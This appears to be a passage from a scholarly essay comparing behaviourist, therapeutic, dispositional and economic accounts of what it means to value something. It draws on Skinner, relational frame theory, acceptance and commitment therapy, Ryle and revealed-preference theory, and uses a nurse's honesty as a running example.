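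Rottschaefer points out that Skinner meant more than bare survival. His goals for anyone designing a culture included medical care, education, a healthy environment, respect for tradition and a willingness to experiment. Skinner also thought that the usual moral judgements would often pass the test of survival. He asked why a government should not massacre the people of a captured city. One answer is that it is wrong. Another is that it would provoke fiercer resistance, frighten other countries into attacking, and make the government's own citizens harder to govern. The second answer depends on those predictions, so the test of survival would supply no objection to a massacre if the government could expect to avoid such consequences.

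### A value inferred from behaviour

Skinner's main argument against inner causes appears in a discussion of political freedom. He objects to the claim that a man rebels because he has a philosophy of freedom. People infer the philosophy from his rebelling, Skinner argues, so they cannot use it as a satisfactory explanation, "at least until it is in turn explained". The same objection would apply to anyone who explained the nurse's conduct by a value inside her. If a colleague saw her admit a mistake, concluded that she values honesty, and then cited this value to explain the admission, the colleague would only have redescribed the admission.

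Skinner called a supposed mental cause an explanatory fiction when it could not be found apart from the behaviour it was meant to explain. *A Psychological Analysis of Verbal Behavior* (2014) applies the term to John Locke's theory that an idea in the speaker's mind leads her to choose words, which then produce an idea in the listener. Nobody can find these ideas apart from the words.

His final clause, about the philosophy being explained in turn, allows for a better explanation. We might learn that the nurse came to value honesty because a ward sister praised her for admitting mistakes. Skinner would then say that the praise explains her conduct, and that the value between them adds nothing to what we can predict or change. He was chiefly interested in change, and in passages of *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* excerpted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2021), he says that we have to change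 the contingencies whether we think they cause the behaviour itself or the feelings that supposedly explain it. He also takes up the psychologist Abraham Maslow's description of "valuelessness" as emptiness and having nothing to believe in, and replies that such people lack effective reinforcers. On this view, a hospital whose staff have stopped reporting errors should look at what happens to those who report them before it runs a course on integrity.

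The advice is sensible, and the argument is right when someone infers a value from one act and uses it to explain that same act. But the argument does not rule out values as causes. A doctor may infer an infection from a fever, and the infection still causes the fever. Her diagnosis becomes informative when it predicts other things, such as the result of a blood test or the effect of an antibiotic. A cause can also have causes of its own, as infections do, and still be a cause.

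In *The Case Against B.F. Skinner* (1971), a review of Skinner's book, the linguist Noam Chomsky imagines an engineer who can observe only what goes into an unfamiliar device and what comes out. He argues that a rational engineer would form a theory of the device's internal states and test it against further observations. Skinner had argued that physics advanced once physicists stopped attributing wishes to falling bodies. Chomsky replies that this worked because rocks have no wishes, and that it would be a reason to stop attributing wishes to people only if people had none either.

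Skinner would reply that theories of inner states do harm in practice. In the preface to *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, he recalls arguing in 1950 that theories explaining learning by events in the mind, the nervous system or a "conceptual system" had not stimulated good research and gave people false confidence about how much they knew. Later results could overturn this judgement about which research is productive. Experiments on what animals learn without reinforcement, and on what they do when a reward loses its worth, bear directly on it.

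### Private events and pleasure

Skinner held that private thoughts and feelings follow the same principles as public behaviour, though critics have often misread him as denying that they exist. He defended his view with an analogy from physics. When a man tosses a penny into the air, physicists have to assume that he also pushes the earth slightly downwards, although nobody could measure it. In the same way, Skinner assumed that the principles he had found in observable behaviour also hold where nobody else can observe.

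So Skinner could accept that the nurse felt uneasy all night, but he would deny that the unease made her apologise. A person who wants food may feel hunger pangs, but Skinner says that wanting is not a feeling, and that feelings are not the reason people act to get what they want. In his view, a person's history both makes them likely to act and produces conditions that they can feel. The nurse's unease and her apology would then both be effects of her history, and neither would cause the other. This claim goes further than saying that feelings exist, and it would be hard to test, because a history that produces the unease will usually produce the tendency to apologise as well.

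The other common misreading is that Skinner equates good things with pleasures. Rottschaefer finds it in three philosophers who wrote about Skinner in the 1970s. Gilbert Fulmer thought that values were, for Skinner, only how people feel about facts, and offered as a counterexample the emperor Caligula, who enjoyed other people's suffering. Max Hocutt accepted that torture would be good for a sadist who enjoyed it, and attributed the resulting relativism to Skinner. George Graham doubted that Skinner could deal with the case of the sadist at all.

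Rottschaefer answers that reinforcement concerns how likely people are to do something, and that pleasure is at most a clue to it. In Skinner's view, nutritious food reinforces eating because it keeps the body working well, not because it tastes good. This correctly describes what Skinner wrote about feelings. But Rottschaefer also says that the science of behaviour deals with reinforcers common to the whole species, which would make some values objective and rule out the sadist's. Ruiz and Roche quote Skinner accepting the label "cultural relativism" and saying that what is good in one culture may not be good in another.

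Skinner's writing gives some support to both readings. In a chapter called *Values*, the behavioural psychologist John Staddon says that Skinner vacillated between explaining values by evolution and saying that they are just reinforcers, whatever these happen to be. Rottschaefer's objective values depend on the evolutionary version. If values are just reinforcers, and cruelty strengthens the sadist's behaviour, then cruelty is among his values whether or not he enjoys it. This seems right as a description of what he values, and it is alarming only if "value" also means what is good.

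### The charge of circularity

If a reinforcer is by definition whatever strengthens behaviour, then it seems empty to explain that a behaviour grew stronger because something reinforced it. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave what became the standard answer in 1950. An experimenter who finds that something strengthens one kind of behaviour can predict that it will strengthen other kinds in other situations. That prediction might be wrong, so the explanation is not empty. For example, if her colleagues' trust makes the nurse double-check doses more often, it should also make her report errors more often when reporting them earns the same trust.

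Rottschaefer adds other ways to avoid the circle. Researchers can measure how often someone does something before and after a consequence is introduced. They can also identify likely reinforcers independently, by asking people how they feel or by tracing a reinforcer to a biological need. Relying on how people say they feel is awkward for a behaviourist, although Skinner did allow that feelings are clues to what reinforces. Tracing reinforcers to biological needs does not help much with a value like honesty, which is only distantly related to needs such as hunger.

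Meehl's answer is good, but a realist about values can give it too. The colleague infers that the nurse values honesty from the way she admits mistakes, and then predicts how she will fill in a tax return or answer a friend who asks for a frank opinion. If predicting new cases is enough to make "reinforcer" explanatory, it should make "value" explanatory too. Behaviourists do have an advantage in testing their explanations, because an experimenter can give or withhold food and praise, but nobody can directly give or withhold a value. Palmer emphasises this, saying that the behaviourist's principles come from the laboratory and are not hypothetical. But being harder to test does not make the realist's explanation circular.

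### Chomsky on "reinforce" outside the laboratory

In a 1959 review of Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky argued that Skinner's technical terms lose their precise meaning when he applies them to ordinary life. In 1971 he extended this argument to values. Skinner had translated "you should read *David Copperfield*" as "you will be reinforced if you read *David Copperfield*". Chomsky says this makes no sense if taken literally, since nobody supposes that laboratory findings about schedules of reinforcement apply to reading a novel. If it just means that you will enjoy the book, then "reinforced" is a less exact substitute for an ordinary word. He thinks Skinner's statements about people are generally either false or trivial.

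A Skinnerian could answer that someone who enjoys *David Copperfield* is likely to read more Dickens, which is a literal claim about the frequency of behaviour. This answer is a little strained for a novel but much less so for honesty. The nurse has dozens of chances a week to tell the truth or not, and her hospital could in principle record what she does and the consequences. So Chomsky's objection is strongest against one-off recommendations and weaker against values that people act on regularly.

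Chomsky's discussion of persuasion is more damaging to Skinner's view. Skinner says that we persuade people by pointing to things associated with good consequences. Chomsky replies that if that were all, an argument would be just as persuasive with its steps in random order, whereas a rational person, at least, cares whether the conclusion follows. He also describes a doctor whose argument about lung cancer convinces a smoker to quit, even though smoking has not yet given the smoker cancer.

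In *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, Skinner addressed cases like the smoker's by distinguishing behaviour that consequences have shaped directly from behaviour that follows a rule. Children learn to respond to instructions such as "turn left" because other people reward them for doing so, and later they can follow new instructions correctly the first time. Palmer's example is driving to Boston, which people do by following a map rather than by setting off at random and getting closer on each trip. A doctor's warning might work in a similar way, and so might a senior nurse's advice always to tell families the truth. This explains how words can change behaviour without a lifetime of trial and error, but not why a good argument should work better than the same sentences shuffled. That depends on how the contents of the sentences are related, and Chomsky is right that Skinner's terms do not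 describe this relation.

This matters for values because people argue about them. The nurse might stop lying to relatives after a friend points out that she would hate being lied to herself. Nothing has yet rewarded or punished her for the change, and the friend may not care what she does. She has seen that her lying conflicts with something else she thinks. Still, Chomsky's argument does not settle what explains such a change if reinforcement does not. The explanation could be an inner state that represents honesty as important, or skill in a shared practice of giving reasons.

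### Survival as a value

Critics within behaviour analysis accept much of Skinner's psychology but object to his use of survival. Zuriff, whose 1987 argument Ruiz and Roche set out, reasons from Skinner's own definitions that if values are reinforcers, the survival of a culture is a value only for people whose behaviour it reinforces. Many groups do not find it reinforcing, and they need not be wrong about any facts. Scientists cannot settle this disagreement by appealing to survival, because the disagreement is about survival itself.

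Skinner partly conceded this in 1953. He wrote that people used to traditional values may hesitate to accept survival as a test, and that "we have no reason to urge them to do so". Cultures that get their members to work for survival are more likely to last, whatever anyone thinks of this. But this is only a prediction about which cultures will last, and a prediction gives nobody a reason to prefer one culture to another. Skinner needed such a reason because he went on to recommend ways of redesigning society.

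Staddon (2004) doubts that scientists could apply Skinner's test even if everyone accepted it. Evolution is unpredictable, so a practice with no provable benefits may help a culture survive, and an apparently useful one may harm it. He gives the example of smoking. According to a study sponsored by Philip Morris, smokers' early deaths saved the Czech state $1,227 each in health care, housing and pensions. Staddon speculates that a society that encouraged smoking, and whose members led short but productive lives, might do better in the long run than one that had to support many old people. The example does not depend on the exact figure, in which a tobacco company had an obvious interest. A practice that nearly everyone thinks harmful could pass Skinner's test, and nobody today could tell whether it would.

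*Science and Human Behavior* contains a reply to this. Skinner says no one can give a final verdict on the survival value of a practice, and he recommends experimenting, preferably in many places at once so that one mistake does not ruin a whole culture. He says people have to guess when science cannot give them an answer, but science helps them guess better. This approach is reasonable for practices whose effects appear within a few years, such as a new way of teaching children to read. It helps less with survival over centuries, because the people who needed the result would die before the experiment ended.

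Neither objection counts against the claim that the nurse values honesty because honesty has been reinforced. Zuriff even relies on it, since his argument works only if a thing is a value for those whose behaviour it reinforces.

### Being reinforced by what one condemns

Frankfurt's unwilling addict keeps taking a drug and wishes he did not. The drug reinforces his behaviour about as strongly as anything can, so on Skinner's view it should be one of his values. But he would say that the drug is ruining his life and that he values his family.

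Skinner can describe the conflict in an addict who condemns his own drug-taking. Drugs reinforce at once, and their aversive consequences come later. Skinner treated self-control and much of ethics as ways of bringing behaviour under the influence of such long-term consequences. Other people also reproach the addict for taking the drug and encourage him when he condemns it, so different consequences have shaped his words and his drug-taking. Skinner gave a similar account of the happy slave, whose masters reward him so skilfully that he never thinks of rebelling. He regarded such a system as a threat, even if the slave is content now, because the harm to him is deferred.

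This explains why the addict says one thing and does another, but not which of the two shows what he values. If every reinforcer is a value, he values both the drug and his family, and if values are whatever controls his behaviour most, he values the drug more. Either way, the theory cannot distinguish wanting something from valuing it, a difference Watson illustrated with his squash player. Skinner could appeal to evolution and say that the drug is not really good because it damages the body. But what is good for the addict may differ from what he values, since he might have valued his family just as much if they had been bad for him.

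Skinner's theory works better for Rafael, who follows football while insisting that it is a waste of time. Football reinforces his watching, so it counts as one of his values whatever he thinks of it. But the theory is right about Rafael because it ignores what he says about his own conduct, which is also why it is wrong about the addict. Later behaviour analysts tried to correct this by arguing that what people say about their lives helps make something a value.

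## Values as verbal motives in behaviour analysis after Skinner

In Skinner's theory, a pigeon's grain and a nurse's honesty were both reinforcers, and he did not specify how human values might differ from those of other animals. Later behaviour analysts thought he had therefore left out what is distinctive about human values. People work for things they have never experienced, such as a good name after death, and what they say about these things seems to be part of the reason why they do.

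The psychologist Steven Hayes and his colleagues tried to explain how words could have this effect without going back to inner causes. Their relational frame theory, set out in a 2001 book, treats human language as a learned way of relating one thing to another.

### An experiment with symbols and shock

In *Transformation of the discriminative and eliciting functions of generalized relational stimuli* (2007), Dougher, Hamilton and colleagues showed undergraduates one of three abstract symbols, A, B or C, above three similar shapes of different sizes. The students learned to pick the smallest shape when they saw A, the middle one when they saw B and the largest when they saw C. Next they learned to press a key at a steady rate for B. Without being taught how fast to press for the other symbols, they pressed more slowly for A and faster for C.

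The researchers then paired B with a mild shock and measured changes in skin conductance, which rises when people sweat and is a common sign of fear. Six of the eight students reacted least to A, more to B and most to C, although C had never been paired with a shock.

Resemblance does not easily explain this result. An animal that has learned to fear one tone will usually fear similar tones too, but less strongly. These students reacted more strongly to C, a harmless symbol, than to the symbol that had come with the shock, as if C meant a bigger shock.

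Relational frame theorists say that the students had derived a relation between the symbols, because they responded to C as "more than" B without direct training on that pair. *Recent Developments in RFT Encourage Interbehavioral Field-Based Views of Human Language* illustrates how people do the same with ordinary comparisons. Someone who hears that Ann is taller than Beth and that Beth is taller than Carol can work out that Beth is shorter than Ann and that Carol is shorter than both.

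The change in the students' reactions is a transformation of function. B acquired a new function as a signal for shock, which changed the functions of A and C according to their relations to B. If the students had learned that C was the same as B, the theory would predict similar reactions to both.

On this theory, children learn to relate things because other people reward them for doing so in many different cases. Eventually they can relate things in ways that do not depend on appearance, as when Americans treat a dime as worth more than a nickel although it is smaller. A "relational frame" is one such way of relating, for example by comparison or opposition. *Reconstructing RFT through the Lens of the Interbehavioral Field* quotes the 2001 book's warning against thinking of a frame in mechanical terms, since a frame is something people do and not a part inside them.

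Munnelly, Stewart and Dymond (2019), in *Symbolic Generalization of Discriminative Functions*, object that Dougher's students may not have related the symbols to one another. The students repeatedly chose large shapes when they saw C, so C may simply have acquired the effects of large things. Dougher and colleagues had also used A to teach students a ranking of four equal-sized coloured circles. Five of six students then pressed more slowly for the "smaller" circle and faster for the "larger" one, but the effects of size could have passed from the shapes to A and from A to the circles.

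To avoid this problem, Munnelly and her colleagues first taught people signs for "more than" and "less than", using pictures such as four bicycles and two bicycles. They then used the signs to rank five new symbols, training only neighbouring pairs, and taught participants to press at a steady rate for the middle symbol. In the first experiment, half of the participants pressed more for the higher symbols and less for the lower ones. None did so when the symbols appeared in a fixed order, but three out of four did in an experiment that repeated the test. The effect seems real but less dependable than one would expect if it underlies all human language.

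### How "honesty" could make an act rewarding

Suppose the nurse learned as a child to connect the word "honest" with "good" and with people she admired. As a student on a ward, she has to fill in a form whenever she nearly gives a patient the wrong dose, and so far this has only embarrassed her. Then a tutor tells her that reporting a near miss is what honesty means in a hospital. If she now relates the form to honesty, some of the word's effects on her may transfer to the form, and filling it in could become rewarding before anyone has thanked her for it.

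Blackledge and Barnes-Holmes, in *Core Processes in Acceptance and Commitment Therapy*, call words that work this way formative augmentals, because they establish something new as a reinforcer. In their example, a parent rushes home from work to take a daughter to dance practice, and thinking "I'm doing this for my daughter" may give the frustrating journey some of the warmth of being with her. A motivative augmental temporarily strengthens a reinforcer that already works. If a colleague reminds the nurse that families appreciate a straight answer very much, just before she sees a relative, their appreciation may influence her more for the next few minutes.

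This offers an alternative to Skinner's explanation that the nurse apologised because she had been reproached for earlier lies. She may instead have related what she had told the relative to the word "dishonest", and owning up to the word "honest".

The theory also gives behaviourists a partial answer to Chomsky, who objected that reinforcement could not explain why it matters how the steps of an argument fit together. It treats simple inferences, such as working out that Carol is shorter than Ann, as learned behaviour. When a friend points out that the nurse would hate being lied to herself, the nurse can relate her own position to the relative's. The theory explains how she might reach the conclusion, but not what makes it a good one. Like Skinner's interpretations, this explanation also relies on a learning history that nobody recorded.

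### What the therapy means by a value

Hayes and other psychologists developed acceptance and commitment therapy alongside the theory. Therapists who use it encourage clients to accept painful thoughts as a normal part of life and to act on their values anyway. Its founders defined values in 1999 as "verbally construed global desired life consequences". Kelly Wilson and Troy DuFrene later wrote a longer definition, which appears in *Lessons Learned in Digital Health Promotion*.

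Values, in this definition, are "verbally constructed", so grain is not a value for a pigeon, however hard the pigeon works to get it. They are also "consequences of ongoing, dynamic, evolving patterns of activity". Being honest is such a pattern because the nurse can never finish doing it, whereas apologising to the relative is a goal she can complete. Therapists treat values more as ways of behaving than as outcomes. If a client says that she values close relationships, Blackledge and Barnes-Holmes would help her identify what she can bring to them, because she cannot control how other people respond.

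A value must also "establish predominant reinforcement" for the activity, making certain consequences the main ones that keep the activity going. Finally, this reinforcement must be "intrinsic in engagement in the valued behavioral pattern itself". If honesty is the nurse's value, telling the truth is rewarding because it is honest, even when the relative walks away angry. Honesty is not her value if she tells the truth only to earn thanks.

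The definition deals with the unwilling addict better than Skinner's did, because a drug can reinforce his behaviour without being a value he has constructed in words. Blackledge and Barnes-Holmes add that values must give access to stable, long-term positive reinforcement, which would exclude drugs because chronic use usually makes life worse. But here they confuse what someone values with what is good for him, since a dissident may value telling the truth even if it brings him nothing but prison.

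Rafael is a difficult case for this definition, although Skinner's theory described him correctly. He says only that following football is not worthwhile, so he has apparently not constructed any verbal value that watching it could serve. By this definition he does not value football, however much he cares about the result.

In *Values as Leading Principles in Acceptance and Commitment Therapy*, Robb (2007) agrees that values are verbal but criticises the words "desired" and "consequences" in the 1999 definition. Few people want a dentist to drill their teeth, although many approve of it on reflection. Robb stopped approving of smoking long before he stopped wanting to smoke. He also thinks that people approve of a pursuit more than of its results, since a person can choose to go fishing but not to catch fish.

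This is close to Watson's distinction between wanting and valuing. But Robb uses "important" as a verb to stress that valuing is an activity. He quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who denied that a man has benevolence in the way he has dollars in his pocket-book.

### Free choice without uncaused choice

Wilson and DuFrene's definition begins with the words "freely chosen", which is surprising in a tradition that explains behaviour by a person's history and circumstances. Blackledge and Barnes-Holmes say that history and circumstances determine what people value. A "free" choice therefore still has causes, and they seem to mean that it is free from two particular kinds of control.

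The therapists want values to be things that clients want to do rather than things they feel they must do. But a client may name a value to win other people's approval, for example because she expects her therapist to like it. Clients may also name values to avoid something. A man might say that he values success at work partly because work gives him an excuse not to deal with his wife's drinking.

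This is a reasonable use of the word, since people also call a signature free when nobody forced the signer, whatever else caused it. It is harder to apply to real cases. The nurse may have become honest because a ward sister praised her, but honesty could still be her value, since Blackledge and Barnes-Holmes accept that people can acquire values through past rewards or by watching others. The important question is whether approval still controls what she does, and one test would be how she behaves when nobody else will know. Therapists can rarely observe this, and a therapist who welcomes a value because it sounds freely chosen is also giving approval.

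The 1999 manual illustrates choice with an exercise in which the client picks one fist or the other. Robb replies that any living organism can do this. He argues that choosing a value requires a person to see an act in relation to the rest of her life, because treating some things as important means giving up others.

### Testing whether value words motivate

Ju and Hayes (2008), in *Verbal establishing stimuli*, tested whether people do more to get a reward when they see something that stands for it. Young children did, both with ordinary words and with symbols learned during the experiment. College students gave similar results on a computer task in which this effect competed with signals they had learned to follow. These experiments support the idea of a motivative augmental. However, the consequences in them already worked as rewards, and making someone want such a reward is not the same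 as giving them a value.

In *An Examination of Transformation of Evaluative and Consequential Functions through Derived Relations*, Sandoz, Bordieri and colleagues asked 34 undergraduates to write for ten minutes about their most deeply held values and then choose words for them. The students also supplied words for values that meant little to them, including some they would be ashamed for others to find out they didn't care about. The students then learned to match some of their words to abstract shapes.

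All of the students could reverse the relations they had learned, and all but one could combine them to derive new ones. Their ratings of indirectly related shapes also changed, as did their approach and escape behaviour. A value may therefore influence how someone treats a thing she has never directly connected with it. But the students already had these values before the experiment, so the results do not show how people acquire values.

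The effect also occurs with pleasant words that few people would call one of their values, such as "holiday". Sandoz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people learned to relate one nonsense syllable to "cancer" and another to "holiday", and then to relate each syllable to a brand name. Participants gave higher ratings to cola with the brand name linked to "holiday" than to identical cola with the other name.

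Chastain and Dixon (2026), in *Using Equivalence-Based Instruction to Teach Value-Congruent Action Identification to Autistic Teens*, taught three teenagers to relate actions to outcomes, and those outcomes to values the teenagers had named. Two could then name an action that fitted a value without being taught that link, while the third needed further examples and only partly succeeded. This skill may be useful in therapy, but naming an action that fits a value is easier than carrying it out.

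The evidence from larger groups is modest. Sandoz and colleagues describe a 2017 trial by Peters and colleagues with students on a statistics course. One group of 112 wrote about why their most important value mattered to them, and another group of 109 wrote about why their least important value might matter to other people. The results were mixed, with small benefits for numeracy. The exercise comes from social psychology, not from the therapy, but it tests writing about values separately from the rest of a treatment.

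*Associations Between Six Core Processes of Psychological Flexibility and Functioning*, a meta-analysis, combined 15 correlations from ten studies of chronic pain. Patients with higher scores for values tended to function better. The overall correlation was 0.31, which corresponds to about a tenth of the variation in functioning between patients. The correlation was 0.45 for psychological functioning and 0.27 for physical functioning. Living by their values may help people cope with pain, but it is also easier to do so when pain interferes less.

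### Does the therapy support the theory?

McLoughlin and Roche (2023), in *ACT*, accept that many randomised trials show that acceptance and commitment therapy works. They argue, however, that researchers have asserted its connection with relational frame theory without substantiating it. Roche helped to edit the 2001 book on the theory, so this criticism comes from within the field.

They re-examine a review that counted 521 papers on the theory from 2009 to 2016. Only 55% were empirical, and the reviewers classed many of those as something other than research on the theory itself. At most 160 remained, and 47 of those used a single test of implicit bias. Many of the basic experiments had fewer than ten participants.

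McLoughlin and Roche single out one exception, a small randomised trial in which Sierra and colleagues tested the theory's prediction that relating pain to a value will change the pain's function and help people persist. Volunteers endured painful cold after imagining that they were swimming through a cold swamp towards something they valued, and the results supported the prediction. The same group later extended the result, but in 2020 Pendrous and colleagues found no effect in a preregistered replication, whose plan they had recorded in advance. This failure matters more to the theory of values than the small samples in other studies, because the trial tested whether a value can transform an unpleasant act.

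McLoughlin and Roche acknowledge that the replication may have missed a real effect and that small experiments have long given behaviour analysts close control over what they study, and they consider the theory promising. But the success of the therapy cannot make up for the missing evidence, because clients might benefit from thinking about what matters to them even if values were inner states of the kind that Schwartz describes. McLoughlin and Roche also find virtually no research on how to help people clarify their values, which is a serious gap for anyone who believes that people construct their values in words.

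### Values that nobody has to defend

Hayes gave the scientist's own values a central place in a philosophy called functional contextualism. On this view, an analysis is true if it helps the scientist reach a goal she chose beforehand. She can state her ultimate goal but cannot justify it, because any justification would need a further goal. Hayes's examples of possible goals include making sense of the world, looking intelligent and being put in a mental hospital.

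Ruiz and Roche object that this makes the scientist answerable to nobody, since she may keep her values private and cannot be asked to defend them. Skinner's test of survival, whatever its faults, gave other people a public standard for judging research. Ruiz and Roche compare Hayes's view with Machiavelli's, though they do not equate the two. Machiavelli redefined a prince's virtue as willingness to do whatever would get him what he wanted. They recommend Dewey's approach instead, in which a community discusses its values openly and uses scientific inquiry to help decide what to do.

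They also concede a good deal to Hayes. They accept that scientists of any philosophy can behave badly and that contextualists can behave as well as anyone else. They also grant that saying openly that one's goals are personal may put others on their guard and encourage scientists to think about the long-term effects of their work.

Hayes is right that justification has to stop somewhere, but the stopping point need not be private or beyond criticism. Other people can still show that one ultimate aim conflicts with another or has consequences its holder would not accept.

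McLoughlin and Roche raise a similar worry about the therapy, whose philosophy they think permits "a-moral instrumentalism". A therapist could in principle help a client act more effectively on a cruel value. Some people do hold cruel values, so the definition should include them if it is meant to describe the values people hold, but it gives the therapist no reason to refuse to help.

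## Values as patterns in conduct and choice

Skinner and Hayes both wanted to know what makes a person act honestly. Other theorists have started from what people mean when they call someone honest. The word may describe how a person acts, speaks and feels over the years, and be accurate whatever produced that pattern. A Glasgow accent is real in the same way, as a pattern people can hear in someone's speech rather than something hidden behind it.

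### Ryle on vanity

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that a motive such as vanity is a disposition, not an event in the mind that sets off a boast. On his account, to say that a man boasted from vanity is to say that his boast fits a general truth about him, roughly that he does whatever he thinks will win admiration whenever he sees a chance. Ryle called such general statements "inference tickets" because people can use them to predict what the man will do, work out what he probably did in the past, and explain or influence what he does now.

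Ryle compared two explanations for why a window broke, that a stone hit it and that the glass was brittle. Both are true, but only the first reports an event. Something must likewise have prompted the nurse's apology, perhaps seeing the relative in a corridor. Her honesty explains why she then apologised when another person might have walked past.

Sugar shows that it is soluble only by dissolving, but a nurse who values honesty shows it in many ways. She corrects drug charts, squirms when praised for a colleague's work, likes blunt people and gets annoyed by misleading leaflets. Daniel Dennett, a former student of Ryle's, writes in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* that a bank can, and legally must, spell out exactly how it will treat a depositor, but that Ryle knew better than to define vanity by inputs and outputs. No list of honest acts would be complete either. This makes the account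 hard to test, since a single lie does not refute it, but it matches how people use the word "honest". People forgive an honest person one lie and stop calling her honest after enough of them. Place (1999), in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, counts the analysis of dispositions among Ryle's achievements, though he puts the "ghost in the machine", Ryle's mocking name for a mind hidden inside the body, among the failures.

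### Chisholm, Geach and Putnam

Ryle's description of the vain man includes the word "thinks". The example of the dentist's appointment rests on an objection that Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each made in 1957, that what someone does because of one mental state depends on her other mental states. Honest people say what they believe, so a nurse who has misread a chart can honestly say something false. If we defined honesty without mentioning beliefs, it would become a tendency to say true things, and the nurse would count as dishonest for misreading the chart.

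This objection defeats any attempt to translate "she values honesty" into words for bodily movements. It is weaker against the view that valuing honesty is a pattern among a person's beliefs, feelings and actions. But that view explains values by means of other mental states, and a realist can ask whether those states are inner causes.

In the 1960s Hilary Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans", adults who have trained themselves never to wince or cry out, however much something hurts, though they still mention their pain. He then imagined people who have gone further and no longer even talk about pain. If such people are possible, someone can be in pain without any disposition to show it.

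The case is less persuasive when applied to values. Someone who hides their pain still feels it, and an article in The Philosophers' Magazine objects to Ryle that no description of behaviour captures how an experience feels. But valuing honesty does not obviously feel like anything in particular. Suppose a nurse lies as readily as everyone around her and says she has no use for the truth. If each lie troubles her privately, a dispositional theorist can count her unease as part of the pattern. If it doesn't, and she would feel no regret in any other circumstances, it is hard to see what her valuing honesty would amount to. On Jahn and Beck's layer-account, a depressed man can still value a relationship that no longer moves him. Only someone who already accepts that account is likely to say that the nurse values honesty.

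### Samuelson's consistency condition

Economists arrived at a similar position because they wanted a theory of consumers that did not depend on measuring satisfaction. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a condition that mentions only choices, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. In plain words, adapted from *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, someone who picks *x* when she could have had *y* must not pick *y* on another occasion when she could have had *x*. If *C*(*S*) stands for whatever she chooses from a menu *S*, and ∈ means "belongs to", the condition is:

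if *x* ∈ *C*(*S*), *y* ∈ *S* and *y* ∉ *C*(*S*), then *y* ∉ *C*(*T*) for every menu *T* that contains *x*.

When a person's choices meet this condition across enough different sets of options, an economist can rank the options so that the person always chooses the highest-ranked one available. That ranking is the person's revealed preference. A nurse who turns down a better-paid job to stay in one where she can speak frankly reveals that she ranks her current job higher, and the economist doesn't need to ask what she was thinking. Some computer scientists now infer rewards from behaviour in a similar way.

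### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen devised a case in which sensible choices break the rule. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, set it out in symbols. A guest at a dinner table can take the last apple in the basket (*y*) or take nothing (*x*), and she takes nothing. Had the basket held a second apple (*z*), she would have taken one:

*C*({*x*, *y*}) = {*x*}

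*C*({*x*, *y*, *z*}) = {*y*}

Her first choice implies that she prefers taking nothing (*x*) to taking apple *y*. In the second case she could again take nothing, but she takes *y*, which violates Samuelson's condition. No single ranking of the three options fits both choices, because the first requires *x* above *y* and the second requires the reverse.

Someone who takes an apple when there are several but declines the last one can look inconsistent if we don't know that she is being polite. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concluded that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms.

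In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. These choices also break the rule, but here the offer of cocaine changes what the guest believes about the host. An economist who saw only the choices could not tell whether a value or a belief was responsible.

Bossert and Suzumura try to reconcile Sen's example with the standard theory. They represent the norm as a list of options the guest may not take from particular menus. Here the list has one entry, *y* when the only alternative is *x*. Her choice then only has to be the best of the permitted options. With one apple in the basket, taking nothing is her only permitted option, so choosing it is no evidence about her taste for apples. A ranking with *y* above *x* now fits both choices.

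The method works, but it allows any norm that leaves at least one permitted option on each menu. An economist could therefore make any choices look consistent by assuming a norm that forbids whatever the person did not choose from each menu. Sen's conclusion still holds, because the economist can avoid this only with other evidence that the guest cares about politeness, such as what she says or what is customary where she lives.

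The nurse seems to break Samuelson's condition too. On the first day she could tell the relative the truth or leave him with a comforting falsehood, and she chose the falsehood. The next day she had the same two options and chose the truth. An economist could reply that comforting a man in distress is a different option from leaving a calmer man deceived. But if every difference between two occasions makes the options different, the condition no longer forbids anything. Somebody has to decide which differences matter, and it is hard to do that without some idea of what she values. (People also reverse their choices when only the form of the question changes, which is a separate problem.)

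### Choice data with and without minds

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict version of revealed preference in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008). According to Dietrich and List's *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), Gul and Pesendorfer hold that economists should test theories only against choices, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory.

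Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2006), thought their best point was that results in one field cannot contradict results in another if the two are about different things. A study of cats cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers, and a brain scan that showed the dinner guest longing for the last apple would not refute a theory that predicts only that she will leave it. But he also thought they came close to separating economics from psychology by definition. An economist may well be able to forecast who takes apples without knowing what anyone thinks or feels, but it does not follow that politeness is only a pattern of behaviour.

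Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, has argued that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. A nurse who picks up a mislabelled vial, for example, chooses the wrong drug but does not prefer it. Hausman regards beliefs and desires as part of commonsense reality, like tables and chairs, so he thinks economists can refer to them without postulating anything exotic.

Dietrich and List grant that nobody can observe preferences directly, but they think the sceptic needs a further argument. They compare preferences with electrons. Scientists accept unobservable things when their best theories require them, and nearly every theory of economic decisions includes something that plays the role of a preference or belief. They conclude that economists should treat preferences as real, at least provisionally. Even if choices were the only evidence, the theories could be about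 more than choices, just as archaeologists dig up pots to find out how people lived.

In Dietrich and List's version of the dinner party, the guest takes a medium-sized apple when there is also a large one and a small one, but takes the small one when the large one has gone. She may be polite, or she may want the others to approve of her. Dietrich and List say there can be a fact about which explanation is correct, because the two may lead us to expect different reports from her and different choices elsewhere. Gul and Pesendorfer could use the different choices as further choice data. For example, a guest who only wants approval should take the large apple when nobody will find out. So the two sides clearly disagree only if both explanations imply the same choice in every situation she could face.

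In *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* (2020), Clarke argues that if a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, hypotheses about mental states amount to hypotheses about dispositions to produce certain outputs from certain inputs. If he is right, the position Dietrich and List defend is closer to Ryle's than to the view that mental states are hidden causes. In *How mindless is standard economics really?*, Schipper argues against Gul and Pesendorfer that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because its theories have content that no general choice procedure could reveal.

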